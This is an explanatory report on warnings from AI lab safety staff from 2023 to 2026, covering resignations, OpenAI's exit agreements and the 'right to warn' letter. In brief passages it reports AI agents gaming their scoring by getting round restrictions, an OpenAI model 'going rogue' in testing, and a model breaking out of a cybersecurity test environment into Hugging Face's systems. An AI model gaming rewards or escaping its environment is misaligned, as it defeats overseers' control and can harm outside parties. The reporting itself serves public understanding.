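# Resignations and warning letters from AI safety staff: what the public and lawmakers made of them

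## What is an insider warning, and who has given one?

An insider warning is a public statement about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by a current or former employee of a company that builds it. Employees have given such warnings when resigning, in open letters and in testimony to legislators. The best-known series of warnings began in May 2023, when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google, and was continuing at the end of 2026.

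Executives warn about AI too, and the term does not cover them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in 2025 that AI had a 25% chance of leading to disastrous outcomes, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. An executive who says this stays in charge and can act on the worry. An employee who says it has usually given something up or taken a risk. (The line is not perfectly clean: Anthropic co-founders signed a staff letter in July 2026.)

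### The companies, the work and the worry

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of the warnings come from insiders at three of them: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude and was founded by an earlier wave of OpenAI safety staff; and Google DeepMind, Google's AI division. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also build such models.

Safety staff are the employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of a lab's models. Some work on alignment, the problem of getting a powerful AI system to do what people intend. Others test models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI set up a Preparedness team for this in December 2023. According to the newsletter Obsolete, the team's rulebook covered cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Safety staff also design safeguards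 around released models and write the documents in which a company explains its precautions. Most technical employees instead work on making the models more capable. Pretraining, the stage in which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, is part of that work.

The recurring concern in the warnings is loss of human control. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, describes it fairly precisely. According to Inc. Russia, he thinks control is lost when autonomous AI systems determine the course of events and people and governments can no longer intervene effectively. He argues that training rewards AI agents for completing tasks, and that agents sometimes score well by getting round a restriction or exploiting a fault in the scoring. This could be disastrous if the system is strong, rather than just a nuisance. He adds that if AI systems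 can design their own successors, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement, their abilities could grow faster than anyone's means of checking them.

In September 2026 Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He describes these as personal estimates, and there is no accepted model for calculating them. Other researchers think the more immediate dangers are people using AI for cyberattacks, weapons or mass disinformation, and doubt that extinction is close.

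Several researchers who left Google DeepMind in 2026 objected instead to contracts that let the US military use Google's models on classified networks. Google has limited sight of what happens on those networks and no clear power to veto it, according to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*.

### The forms a warning takes

Many people who leave over safety may never say so. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the OpenAI staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence) had left. Someone who leaves silently gives up the job and, normally, any unvested equity, meaning shares or rights to shares not yet earned through length of service. The public gets no evidence from such a departure, and reporters supply the motive. OpenAI co-founder Ilya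 Sutskever is the standard example. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he stepped down in 2024 over disagreements about safety research, but does not quote him saying so.

A company can also tie money to a departing worker's signature on a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused to sign such terms when he left OpenAI in 2024, putting about $2 million of equity at risk, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı*. OpenAI let him keep the equity after an outcry. His refusal is the clearest case in this history of a costly signal, an act that persuades because it would be too expensive for someone who did not mean it.

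The most common form of warning is a statement on leaving, usually a post on X or a personal blog. The author gives up whatever they would have lost by leaving silently, and may also lose goodwill and future work. These losses vary a good deal from person to person. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, left before his shares there had fully vested but still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to an Agence France-Presse interview in The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026).

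Insiders who give warnings mostly share a judgement and rarely describe what they saw. Steven Adler, an OpenAI safety researcher, called the race toward AGI a "very risky gamble" in a post that Nolan (2025) covered in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. Futurism reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at the same company, published a farewell message about being "unsettled" by a year of changes. Confidentiality duties normally outlast the job, which explains some of the lack of detail. Plenty of public farewells contain no warning. When two co-founders of xAI left in February 2026, Tech Brew (2026) described their posts as amicable.

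An insider risks about as much by publishing an essay in a newspaper or magazine as by writing a post, and an essay leaves room for an argument. David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, published his essay in The Atlantic in October 2026. Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’* reports that he wanted precautions like those in nuclear power and aviation. His main evidence, according to the Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), was OpenAI's failure to stop its own AI from going rogue during testing. OpenAI had already published an account of that incident, so the essay gave readers an insider's useful interpretation of known facts rather than new facts.

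Open letters let people speak while keeping their jobs. Signatories risk retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or any other penalty for speaking up, but the risk is much lower when many people sign. More than 1,100 employees signed the letter of July 2026, and no company can easily punish that many. Google says its policies prohibit retaliation, yet current and former staff told the BBC that speaking publicly about its military work could put their careers at risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Letters tend to contain little evidence, because everyone has to agree on the wording and nobody wants to breach a contract. They are better at showing how widely staff share a view and what they want done.

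Testimony is rarer. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI's Superalignment team (which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people), told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had lost faith that the company would make responsible decisions about AGI on its own; the newsletter Understanding AI quotes the passage. A witness before Congress faces follow-up questions and commits a crime by knowingly lying about something material, so testimony ought to carry more weight than a post with the same words. Testifying also takes preparation and legal advice, and it leaves the witness exposed.

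The last form is a complaint to a regulator. The worker can give documents, names and dates to officials who have the power to check them, often without being publicly identified. Complaints probably contain more evidence than the other forms, but the public sees little of it unless someone leaks the complaint or the agency acts on it.

The size of the audience is therefore a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. Coxon's post contained no documents, yet it passed 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. A post like that can raise an issue's salience (how much people think about it) without changing what they believe. It can also start what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which repetition makes a claim seem more plausible. Lichtenberg notes that true claims can cascade as readily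 as false ones.

### Why few of these people are whistleblowers in law

Journalists often call anyone who speaks against an employer a whistleblower. The legal definition is narrower and covers workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger through legally protected channels. Both parts of that definition are hard to apply to warnings from AI safety staff.

Start with the wrongdoing. American whistleblower statutes mostly attach to breaches of particular laws, such as those on securities fraud or workplace safety. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, complained in 2024 that safety had come second to "shiny products". If he was right, OpenAI had set bad priorities, and bad priorities are legal. The same goes for racing a competitor, or for training a model that its makers cannot be sure of controlling. The military contracts at Google DeepMind permitted "any lawful government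 purpose", so the researchers who resigned over them were objecting to something lawful almost by definition. (California began to widen the protection in 2025, with a statute that covers some reports of catastrophic danger from AI.)

Whistleblower protection also depends on who receives the warning. The laws typically protect a report to an agency, a legislator or someone inside the company with authority to act. They usually don't protect a thread on X or an essay in The Atlantic, even when the danger it describes would qualify.

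One case does fit. In July 2024 it emerged that unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, that the company's staff agreements unlawfully discouraged people from reporting to regulators. They reported an alleged breach of a specific rule to the agency that enforces it. Their complaint was about contracts, and someone complaining that the models themselves were dangerous would have had no such rule to cite.

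### The cases from 2023 to 2026

Hinton comes first because of his standing. His work on neural networks underlies modern AI, he has since won a Nobel Prize, and the press regularly calls him the technology's "godfather". He told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. He said he had left Google so he could talk about the dangers without having to consider the effect on the company, and added that it had behaved responsibly. Unlike nearly everyone who followed, he was warning about the technology and hardly at all about his employer. He has put the odds of disaster at 10% to 20%, but retellings differ on what the figure refers to, as they often do with numbers in these warnings. Lichtenberg attaches it to an AI-driven "catastrophe", while Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* attaches it to AI wiping out humanity.

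Counts of these warnings differ. In September 2026 Lichtenberg counted Coxon's as at least the fifth notable exit or mass statement since 2023. NDTV named nine people, among them Sutskever and two researchers whom OpenAI had fired over alleged leaks. Nikitas (2026), in *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*, counted Coxon and nine others. The table leaves out dismissals and people who gave no public reason of their own. It gives the date of each warning, which sometimes came weeks or months after the person left.

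| Date | Who | Employer and role | Form | Claim | Safety staff? | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton | Google, AI researcher | Newspaper interview on leaving | General AI is nearer than he had thought, and dangerous | No | Lichtenberg |
| Apr 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance researcher | Statement on leaving | Leadership cannot be trusted with superintelligent systems | Yes | NDTV |
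| May 2024 | Gretchen Krueger | OpenAI, policy researcher | Statement on leaving | Labs should slow down and accept democratic oversight | Partly | NDTV |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike | OpenAI, co-lead of Superalignment | Post on X | Safety has come second to products | Yes | Lichtenberg |
| June 2024 | "Right to warn" signatories | OpenAI and Google DeepMind, current and former staff | Open letter | Staff must be free to warn the public | Mixed | The letter |
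| July 2024 | Unnamed whistleblowers | OpenAI | Complaint to the SEC | Staff agreements unlawfully deterred reports to regulators | Unknown | The complaint |
| Sept 2024 | William Saunders | OpenAI, Superalignment researcher | Senate testimony | OpenAI will not make responsible AGI decisions by itself | Yes | Understanding AI |
| Oct 2024 | Miles Brundage | OpenAI, adviser on AGI readiness | Essay on Substack | Neither the labs nor the world are ready for AGI | Yes | His essay |
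| Late 2024 | Rosie Campbell | OpenAI, safety researcher | Farewell message on Substack | Unsettling changes at the company | Yes | Futurism |
| Jan 2025 | Steven Adler | OpenAI, safety researcher | Post on X | The AGI race is a very risky gamble | Yes | Nolan |
| Feb 2026 | Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research | Public resignation letter | The world is in peril, and pressure erodes values | Yes | NDTV |
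| Feb 2026 | Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, researcher | New York Times essay | Advertising gives OpenAI a motive to override its own rules | Partly | Tech Brew |
| July 2026 | Alex Turner | Google DeepMind, alignment researcher | Blog post after leaving | Google signed a Pentagon deal that managers had ruled out | Yes | Mint |
| July 2026 | More than 1,100 employees | Several frontier labs | Open letter | Government should support tools for pacing AI | Mixed | Lichtenberg |
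| Sept 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining researcher | Post on X | Labs are racing to superintelligence and gambling with lives | No | NDTV |
| Sept 2026 | Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, researchers | Statements on leaving | AI may be outrunning alignment research | Yes | Kanchwala (2026), in *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* |
| Oct 2026 | David Robinson | OpenAI, led transparency work | Atlantic essay | The time for trial and error is over | Yes | Business Today |
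| Oct 2026 | Andreas Kirsch | Google DeepMind, AI researcher | Press interview | Oversight is too weak for classified military use | No | Mint |
| Oct 2026 | Sofia Liguori | Google DeepMind, research engineer | Internal letter and press interviews | Military AI makes it easier to escalate war | No | Mint |
| Nov 2026 | Shaya Zarkesh | Anthropic, research infrastructure lead | Essay on his own site | Anthropic has sped up the race | No | Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* |

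Eleven of the eighteen people named in the table held safety jobs. Hinton did not, and neither did Coxon, whose warning reached by far the largest audience. The press and public often mistook Coxon for a safety researcher, but he had spent about three years working on pretraining, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He saw up close how fast the models were improving and heard what colleagues said in private, but his job did not give him firsthand knowledge of the safety tests.

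## What happened when OpenAI's safety researchers left in 2024?

The best-known OpenAI warnings of 2024 came from the Superalignment team, which the company set up in July 2023 and broke up ten months later. Researchers who left said the company was putting products ahead of long-term safety work. A reporter then looked into why so few of them would talk and found that OpenAI had been using contracts to keep former staff quiet. The company dropped those contracts within a week but did not bring back the team.

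### The team and its promised computing power

*Introducing Superalignment* (2023) explains that OpenAI created the team because it expected its existing safety methods to stop working. The company trained its models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the training favours the kind they prefer. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones, which they can't reliably do with a system much smarter than they are. OpenAI admitted that it had no solution for controlling such a system.

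The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a vast amount of computing power. The team would train this system using other AI models to help people judge work too difficult for them to judge alone. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them. OpenAI gave itself four years and put Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, in charge.

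This work needed a lot of compute, meaning time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models. So OpenAI announced that it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounds because it covered only a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, however much more it went on to buy. OpenAI also pledged that computing power to the problem rather than to the team, and said it expected many teams to contribute. CNBC and Tech Brew later described the pledge as a fifth of the company's computing power, which would be far more for a fast-growing company.

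OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept even the smaller promise. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never got close to 20% of the July 2023 total. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more in between. According to these sources, leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. They said Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn. The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

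Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired chief executive Sam Altman and the staff revolted until he returned. The team had relied on Sutskever's standing to win arguments over compute, but he had voted for the firing and never came back to work afterwards. Another source said the shortage went back to the team's first days.

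One person also told Kahn that nobody had defined how to count the 20%. It could have meant 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. In April 2026, The New Yorker reported (in Tech Brew's summary) that the team had received only about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That would have been roughly on schedule if OpenAI had always meant to deliver most of the compute at the end, but a company with that plan would hardly dissolve the team in year one. Because the pledge was so vague, the evidence that OpenAI literally broke it is weaker than the evidence that the team got far less than the public had reason to expect.

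### Who left, and what they gave as their reason

Kahn counted at least eight safety researchers, from several teams, who had left in the months up to late May 2024. Only some of them publicly blamed OpenAI's approach to safety.

William Saunders had left the Superalignment team earlier in the year and gave his reasons most fully in his Senate testimony that September. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in April and posted that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on governance, quit around the same time, but Lawfare reports a public reason only for Kokotajlo.

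Sutskever and Leike left in the week of 13 May, just after OpenAI unveiled GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation. Sutskever made no complaint about safety and wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Later accounts often place him among the protesters, with some basis. He had tried to remove Altman, and according to Tech Brew he had compiled secret memos that put "Lying" first in a list of Altman's habits. The memos are good evidence that he distrusted Altman, but they don't establish why he left six months after the failed firing.

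Leike's first message was just "I resigned". After several days of speculation, he explained why in a thread on X on Friday 17 May. CNN (2024) reported that he had disagreed with the leadership's "core priorities" and had reached a breaking point. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He ended the thread by urging OpenAI's staff to act with the seriousness the work deserved and said he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman and Kahn, 2024).

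Leike's thread is stronger evidence that his team was short of compute than that OpenAI had the wrong priorities. He ran the team, so he knew whether it had enough compute, and five of Kahn's sources backed him up. His complaint about "shiny products" is a judgement, and someone who thought the products harmless could have considered the same budget sensible.

On 22 May, Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, announced that she had quit too. She shared Leike's concerns and had others of her own, and asked people not to misread them as narrow or speculative, according to Gizmodo.

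Altman replied to Leike on X that he was sad to see him go and that the company had more to do. The next day Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer statement from himself and Altman. They thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with each new model. They also argued for learning from rigorous testing, which Kahn took to mean focusing much more on models under development and less on theories about how to control far more powerful ones. That position is defensible because nobody can yet check theories about systems that don't exist. But Kahn and CNBC report nothing in the statement that answered the complaint about compute.

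By then the team was gone. OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them within the company. Its argument was that they would work better inside the wider research division than cloistered on their own. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this seriously, while granting that critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers who sit with the people building the models may well have more influence over them. A separate team, on the other hand, has leaders who can fight for its budget. (Superalignment had such leaders, and mostly lost.)

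OpenAI later closed other teams with similar aims. Rosie Campbell, who left in late 2024, testified at a trial in May 2026 that the company had told her it was dissolving its AGI Readiness team. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that staff could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but Campbell saw none that would let her do the work she cared about. She said it would be difficult to achieve the company's mission without that work. During cross-examination, a lawyer asked her whether she understood that developing AI took massive amounts of compute, such as Microsoft supplied. OpenAI also can't achieve its mission without money and chips, which is the obvious reply to all these complaints. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI closed another team, of seven people, which it had created only in September 2024.

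### How the exit agreements worked

The people who talked to Kahn about compute did so anonymously. Some feared losing their jobs, and some feared losing vested equity, which they had already earned. Confidentiality agreements are common in the technology industry, but IT Brew (2024) noted that a threat to take back vested equity was unusual even there.

Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed the arrangement in Vox, and a follow-up in Vox five days later published the documents behind it. Put together, they show how the pressure worked:

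1. OpenAI paid its staff largely in equity units, which vested as they worked. Staff assumed that vested units were theirs, just as salary already in the bank was theirs.
2. The documents that set up OpenAI's equity holding company contained a condition. Anyone leaving had to sign a release, a promise not to bring legal claims, within 60 days or lose their vested units.
3. The release came with a lifelong promise never to criticise OpenAI. A contract normally needs each side to give something of value, which lawyers call consideration. OpenAI's side of the bargain was letting people keep equity they had already earned.
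4. The person signing also promised to keep the agreement secret. Even admitting that it existed was a breach, and a breach put the equity at risk again.
5. OpenAI gave people very little time. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days. When one person asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity".
6. If someone still refused, OpenAI had another threat. One former employee who turned down the first version and sought legal advice received new paperwork, which said that without a signature he could not take part in future sales of equity.

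The threat in the last step was nearly as bad as cancellation. OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can't sell their units on a stock exchange. They have to wait for a tender offer, in which the company arranges for investors to buy equity from its workers. One such deal in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). A former employee shut out of every tender offer would hold equity worth millions on paper but have no way to turn it into cash. OpenAI could still truthfully say that it had never taken anyone's equity away.

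It is unclear whether these terms would have stood up in court. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening already-vested equity was "egregious and unusual". In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that polices employers' treatment of workers, severely restricted non-disparagement terms in severance agreements, but IT Brew pointed out that its decision didn't cover supervisors. Most people signed without challenging the terms because they had a week to decide and millions of dollars at stake.

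The promise of secrecy particularly harmed outsiders trying to work out what was going on, because they couldn't tell a signer with serious worries from someone with none. For the same reason, the public can learn little from Sutskever's friendly farewell if he left on the same terms.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, with about $2 million at stake. He could have signed, kept the money and not mentioned OpenAI again, as others did. All he gained by refusing was the right to criticise the company, so he must have valued that right highly.

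His refusal is as strong a signal as if he had lost the equity, because when he made the decision he expected to lose it. Under the paperwork at the time, leavers who didn't sign would lose everything. His willingness to accept that loss is evidence that he was sincere, but much weaker evidence that he was right about OpenAI. Because he hadn't signed, he could also confirm on the record that the agreement existed.

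### Six days in May

Piper's story came out on Friday 17 May, the same day as Leike's thread. Afterwards, an OpenAI spokesperson sent Vox a statement that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources said this was a change of policy as they understood it. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

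On Saturday Altman apologised on X. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, said that OpenAI had never used it, and promised to fix the paperwork. He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have."

Vox's story the following Wednesday made that hard to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day threat, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret non-disparagement agreement. Altman had signed the holding company's papers on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the signature page were his. Vox also had a leaked message in which Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team" had caught it about a month earlier. If so,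 people at OpenAI knew about the problem for weeks before Vox reported it, and the company announced a change only afterwards.

None of this proves that Altman lied. Chief executives sign long documents that they haven't read, and a lawyer could have drafted these clauses without explaining them to him. But when Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got there without his knowledge, it didn't get a direct answer. Business Insider's *Silicon Valley doesn't seem to be buying Sam Altman's NDA pleas* (2024) describes the general disbelief. In 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in a court declaration supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused Altman of directly lying to employees about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov was by then working at Anthropic, a competitor, but he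 made the accusation to a court.

Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on the day of the second Vox story. On Thursday 23 May, six days after the first Vox story, OpenAI wrote to its former employees. CNBC, which saw the memo, reported that OpenAI would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. The company would also stop enforcing any promises not to criticise it or recruit its staff. It removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit paperwork, and a spokesperson said the company was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then.

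Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the release covered a majority of former employees but excluded those whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them. Senior staff are probably the most likely to negotiate a mutual promise, and they also have the most to tell. OpenAI also made no firm commitment on tender offers. It told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they now worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. The people Vox had spoken to were still nervous because the holding company's documents gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell.

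Outsiders also had trouble checking which former employees were now free to talk. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an essay from the period, notes how few had publicly confirmed their release. It borrows an idea from internet companies, some of which used to state on their websites that they had never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the statement disappeared, readers could infer that the company had received one. Former employees can similarly say publicly that no agreement binds them. The silence of the others remains ambiguous, but it becomes a little more informative as more people speak up.

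### Why OpenAI changed the contracts and kept its priorities

The resignations and the agreements made news in the same week, often in the same articles, but had very different results. News outlets reported the resignations widely and seriously. Much of the coverage repeated Leike's words or speculated about why Sutskever had left. Lawfare connected the resignations to the attempt to fire Altman, which people could previously have dismissed as corporate politics. OpenAI responded with thanks and a statement of its philosophy.

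Ars Technica's *OpenAI backpedals on scandalous tactic to silence former employees* (2024) called the agreements the most embarrassing scandal of Altman's time as chief executive, and Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. Altman apologised after one day, and OpenAI released most former staff from the agreements after six. So the agreements, rather than the resignations, forced a change within days.

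The Vox stories probably had more effect than Kahn's story about compute in large part because Vox had proof. It had signed contracts that it could compare line by line with Altman's apology. Kahn's story, published on 21 May between the two Vox stories, made an accusation that matters more for AI safety, but it relied on anonymous sources and on a promise that nobody could measure precisely. OpenAI didn't respond to it and faced no obvious consequences for that.

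OpenAI also lost nothing it needed by deleting a clause it said it had never enforced, whereas giving a safety team a fifth of the company's July 2023 compute would have meant taking chips away from products and from training new models. Almost everyone at the company had equity, so the agreements also threatened staff who had no interest in superintelligence, and even those who disagreed with Leike could be angry about the 60-day rule.

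OpenAI faced a third controversy that week over a ChatGPT voice that sounded a lot like Scarlett Johansson, who had refused to let the company use her voice. It withdrew the voice within about a week of the launch, while denying that it had copied her. As with the other two controversies, the complaint was easy to understand and easy to address.

The resignations did have an effect, though. In her first story, Piper set out to explain why former employees were staying so quiet after Sutskever and Leike left. If the two men hadn't resigned in the same week, far fewer people would have been asking, and an article about severance terms might have stayed in the trade press. Once people were interested, the documents gave them something specific to demand.

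The contracts continued to draw criticism after OpenAI dropped them. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes them as one of the grievances behind the open letter of June 2024, and unnamed whistleblowers included restrictive agreements in their complaint to the SEC. On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley, who had campaigned against such agreements for more than a decade, wrote to Altman about that complaint. Grassley (2024) worried that OpenAI's contracts might be stopping its employees from making legally protected reports to regulators.

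## What did the 2024 "right to warn" letter ask for, and did companies grant it?

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of frontier labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, twelve days after OpenAI released most of its former staff from their exit agreements. They asked the labs to commit to four principles that would let staff criticise a company's handling of risk without fear of punishment. OpenAI and Anthropic have since granted most of what the signatories wanted on contracts and part of what they wanted on anonymous reporting. The boldest request was for labs to protect anyone who takes confidential evidence of danger to the public after other channels have failed. No lab seems to have published its own promise to do this.

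### Who signed, and the gap they saw in the law

Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who still worked at Google DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic, was the only current employee of any lab to sign by name. The other six signed anonymously, four of them while still at OpenAI.

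The anonymous signatures are weak evidence of how widely OpenAI's staff shared the concern, because readers can't tell who the signers were or what work they did. They are better evidence that some staff feared the consequences of speaking.

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio (another pioneer of neural networks) and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, endorsed the letter from outside the labs. Their reputations gave it credibility, but their endorsements didn't add inside knowledge of the labs' current models.

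The signatories' argument starts from what the labs know and outsiders don't: what their models can do, how well the safeguards work and how likely different harms are. The labs had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and none to share it with civil society. The signatories didn't expect them to volunteer it, because labs have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, and they didn't think a special corporate structure would change that. (The OpenAI board's failure to remove Altman in 2023 supports them.)

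That left the staff among the few people who could hold the labs to account. But broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the company, which might itself be the problem. Ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough, the signatories wrote, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, give an example from two years later. An OpenAI model broke out of its environment during a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and her co-authors think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

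The signatories' argument applied only while there was no effective government oversight. A lab could fairly reply that the solution is to create that oversight rather than make private exceptions to confidentiality. The signatories would probably welcome oversight too, but legislation takes years, and OpenAI had just shown that a company can change its contracts in a week.

### The four principles and the objections to them

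The signatories first asked each company not to make or enforce any agreement that bans criticism over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. A company could still buy silence about pay or office politics, and it could still refuse to pay severance beyond what someone had earned. The best objection is that almost anything can count as "risk-related". A manager who left after a row about a product launch could call it a safety dispute, and a company that had paid for a quiet parting would get nothing for its money. The signatories didn't explain how to separate a safety complaint from a grudge. Still, a company that mistakes a grudge for a safety complaint suffers some bad publicity, while the opposite mistake may hide a danger.

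They also wanted a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Without a way to verify their anonymity, staff would have to trust the company not to trace them. The obvious worry is that details of unreleased models could leak through the outside body to a competitor or a hostile government. The signatories answered this only by specifying that the organisation should be "appropriate" and expert, and they named no candidate.

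Labs already share confidential information with outsiders they choose. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, early access to a model and to unpublished information about its safeguards. So such material can be shared securely. The disagreement is about whether an employee, rather than the company, may initiate the disclosure.

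The letter next asked companies to support a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns about risk with the public, the board, regulators and independent experts, "so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property interests are appropriately protected". With that condition, the signatories answer the objection companies make most often. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes executives' fear of giving staff free rein to release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, and calls that fear justified.

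The condition works in theory but is hard to apply, because the facts that matter most for safety are often also commercially valuable. A model's score on a test of dangerous abilities, for example, shows the public how risky the model is and competitors how capable it is. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, it could use the exception to block most of the disclosures the principle is meant to protect. The signatories did not define "appropriately", so a company could endorse the principle without changing anything.

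Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risk after other processes have failed. The difficulty is that staff would judge the risk for themselves. A researcher who loses an argument over a launch may sincerely believe the process failed when it worked but led to a different decision. Experts disagree greatly about the dangers of AI, so in a company with thousands of employees, someone will probably consider almost any new model intolerably dangerous. If that person leaks information and turns out to be wrong, the company can't undo the leak.

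The signatories accepted that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, staff would remain free to go public. This would give labs that want to prevent leaks a good reason to create such a process.

They didn't define "adequate" or "failed", but European law shows that a more definite test is possible. OpenAI (2026) summarises it in the European appendix to its Raising Concerns Policy. The law may protect public disclosure if someone reported a concern and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limit. It may also do so if the person reasonably believes that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. Anyone can check whether a deadline has passed, so the first test at least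 doesn't depend on the employee's opinion of the risk. (The European rules concern breaches of EU law, so they wouldn't cover every danger the signatories had in mind.)

### How the labs replied in 2024

OpenAI replied the same day. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders call* (2024), the company said it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate" was crucial, and pointed to an anonymous staff hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee. Android Authority's *AI insiders call for for industry safety and whistleblower protection* (2024) reports that OpenAI also said it had released all former employees from non-disparagement agreements, although Bloomberg had reported an exception for mutual ones.

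None of these measures was a concession to the signatories. OpenAI had already opened the hotline in April, as OpenAI (2026) confirms, and dropped the non-disparagement terms in May. The Decoder reported that Altman sat on the new committee, which made it poorly suited to hearing complaints about him.

OpenAI also objected that disclosures might help "bad actors" misuse its technology and could damage the United States' lead in AI. The objection is serious, because an employee who publishes the details of how a model assists a cyberattack may spread the harm they are warning about. That is a reason to be careful about which details become public, but not a reason to stop former staff from criticising the company in general terms. It is also a much weaker objection to private reports to a regulator.

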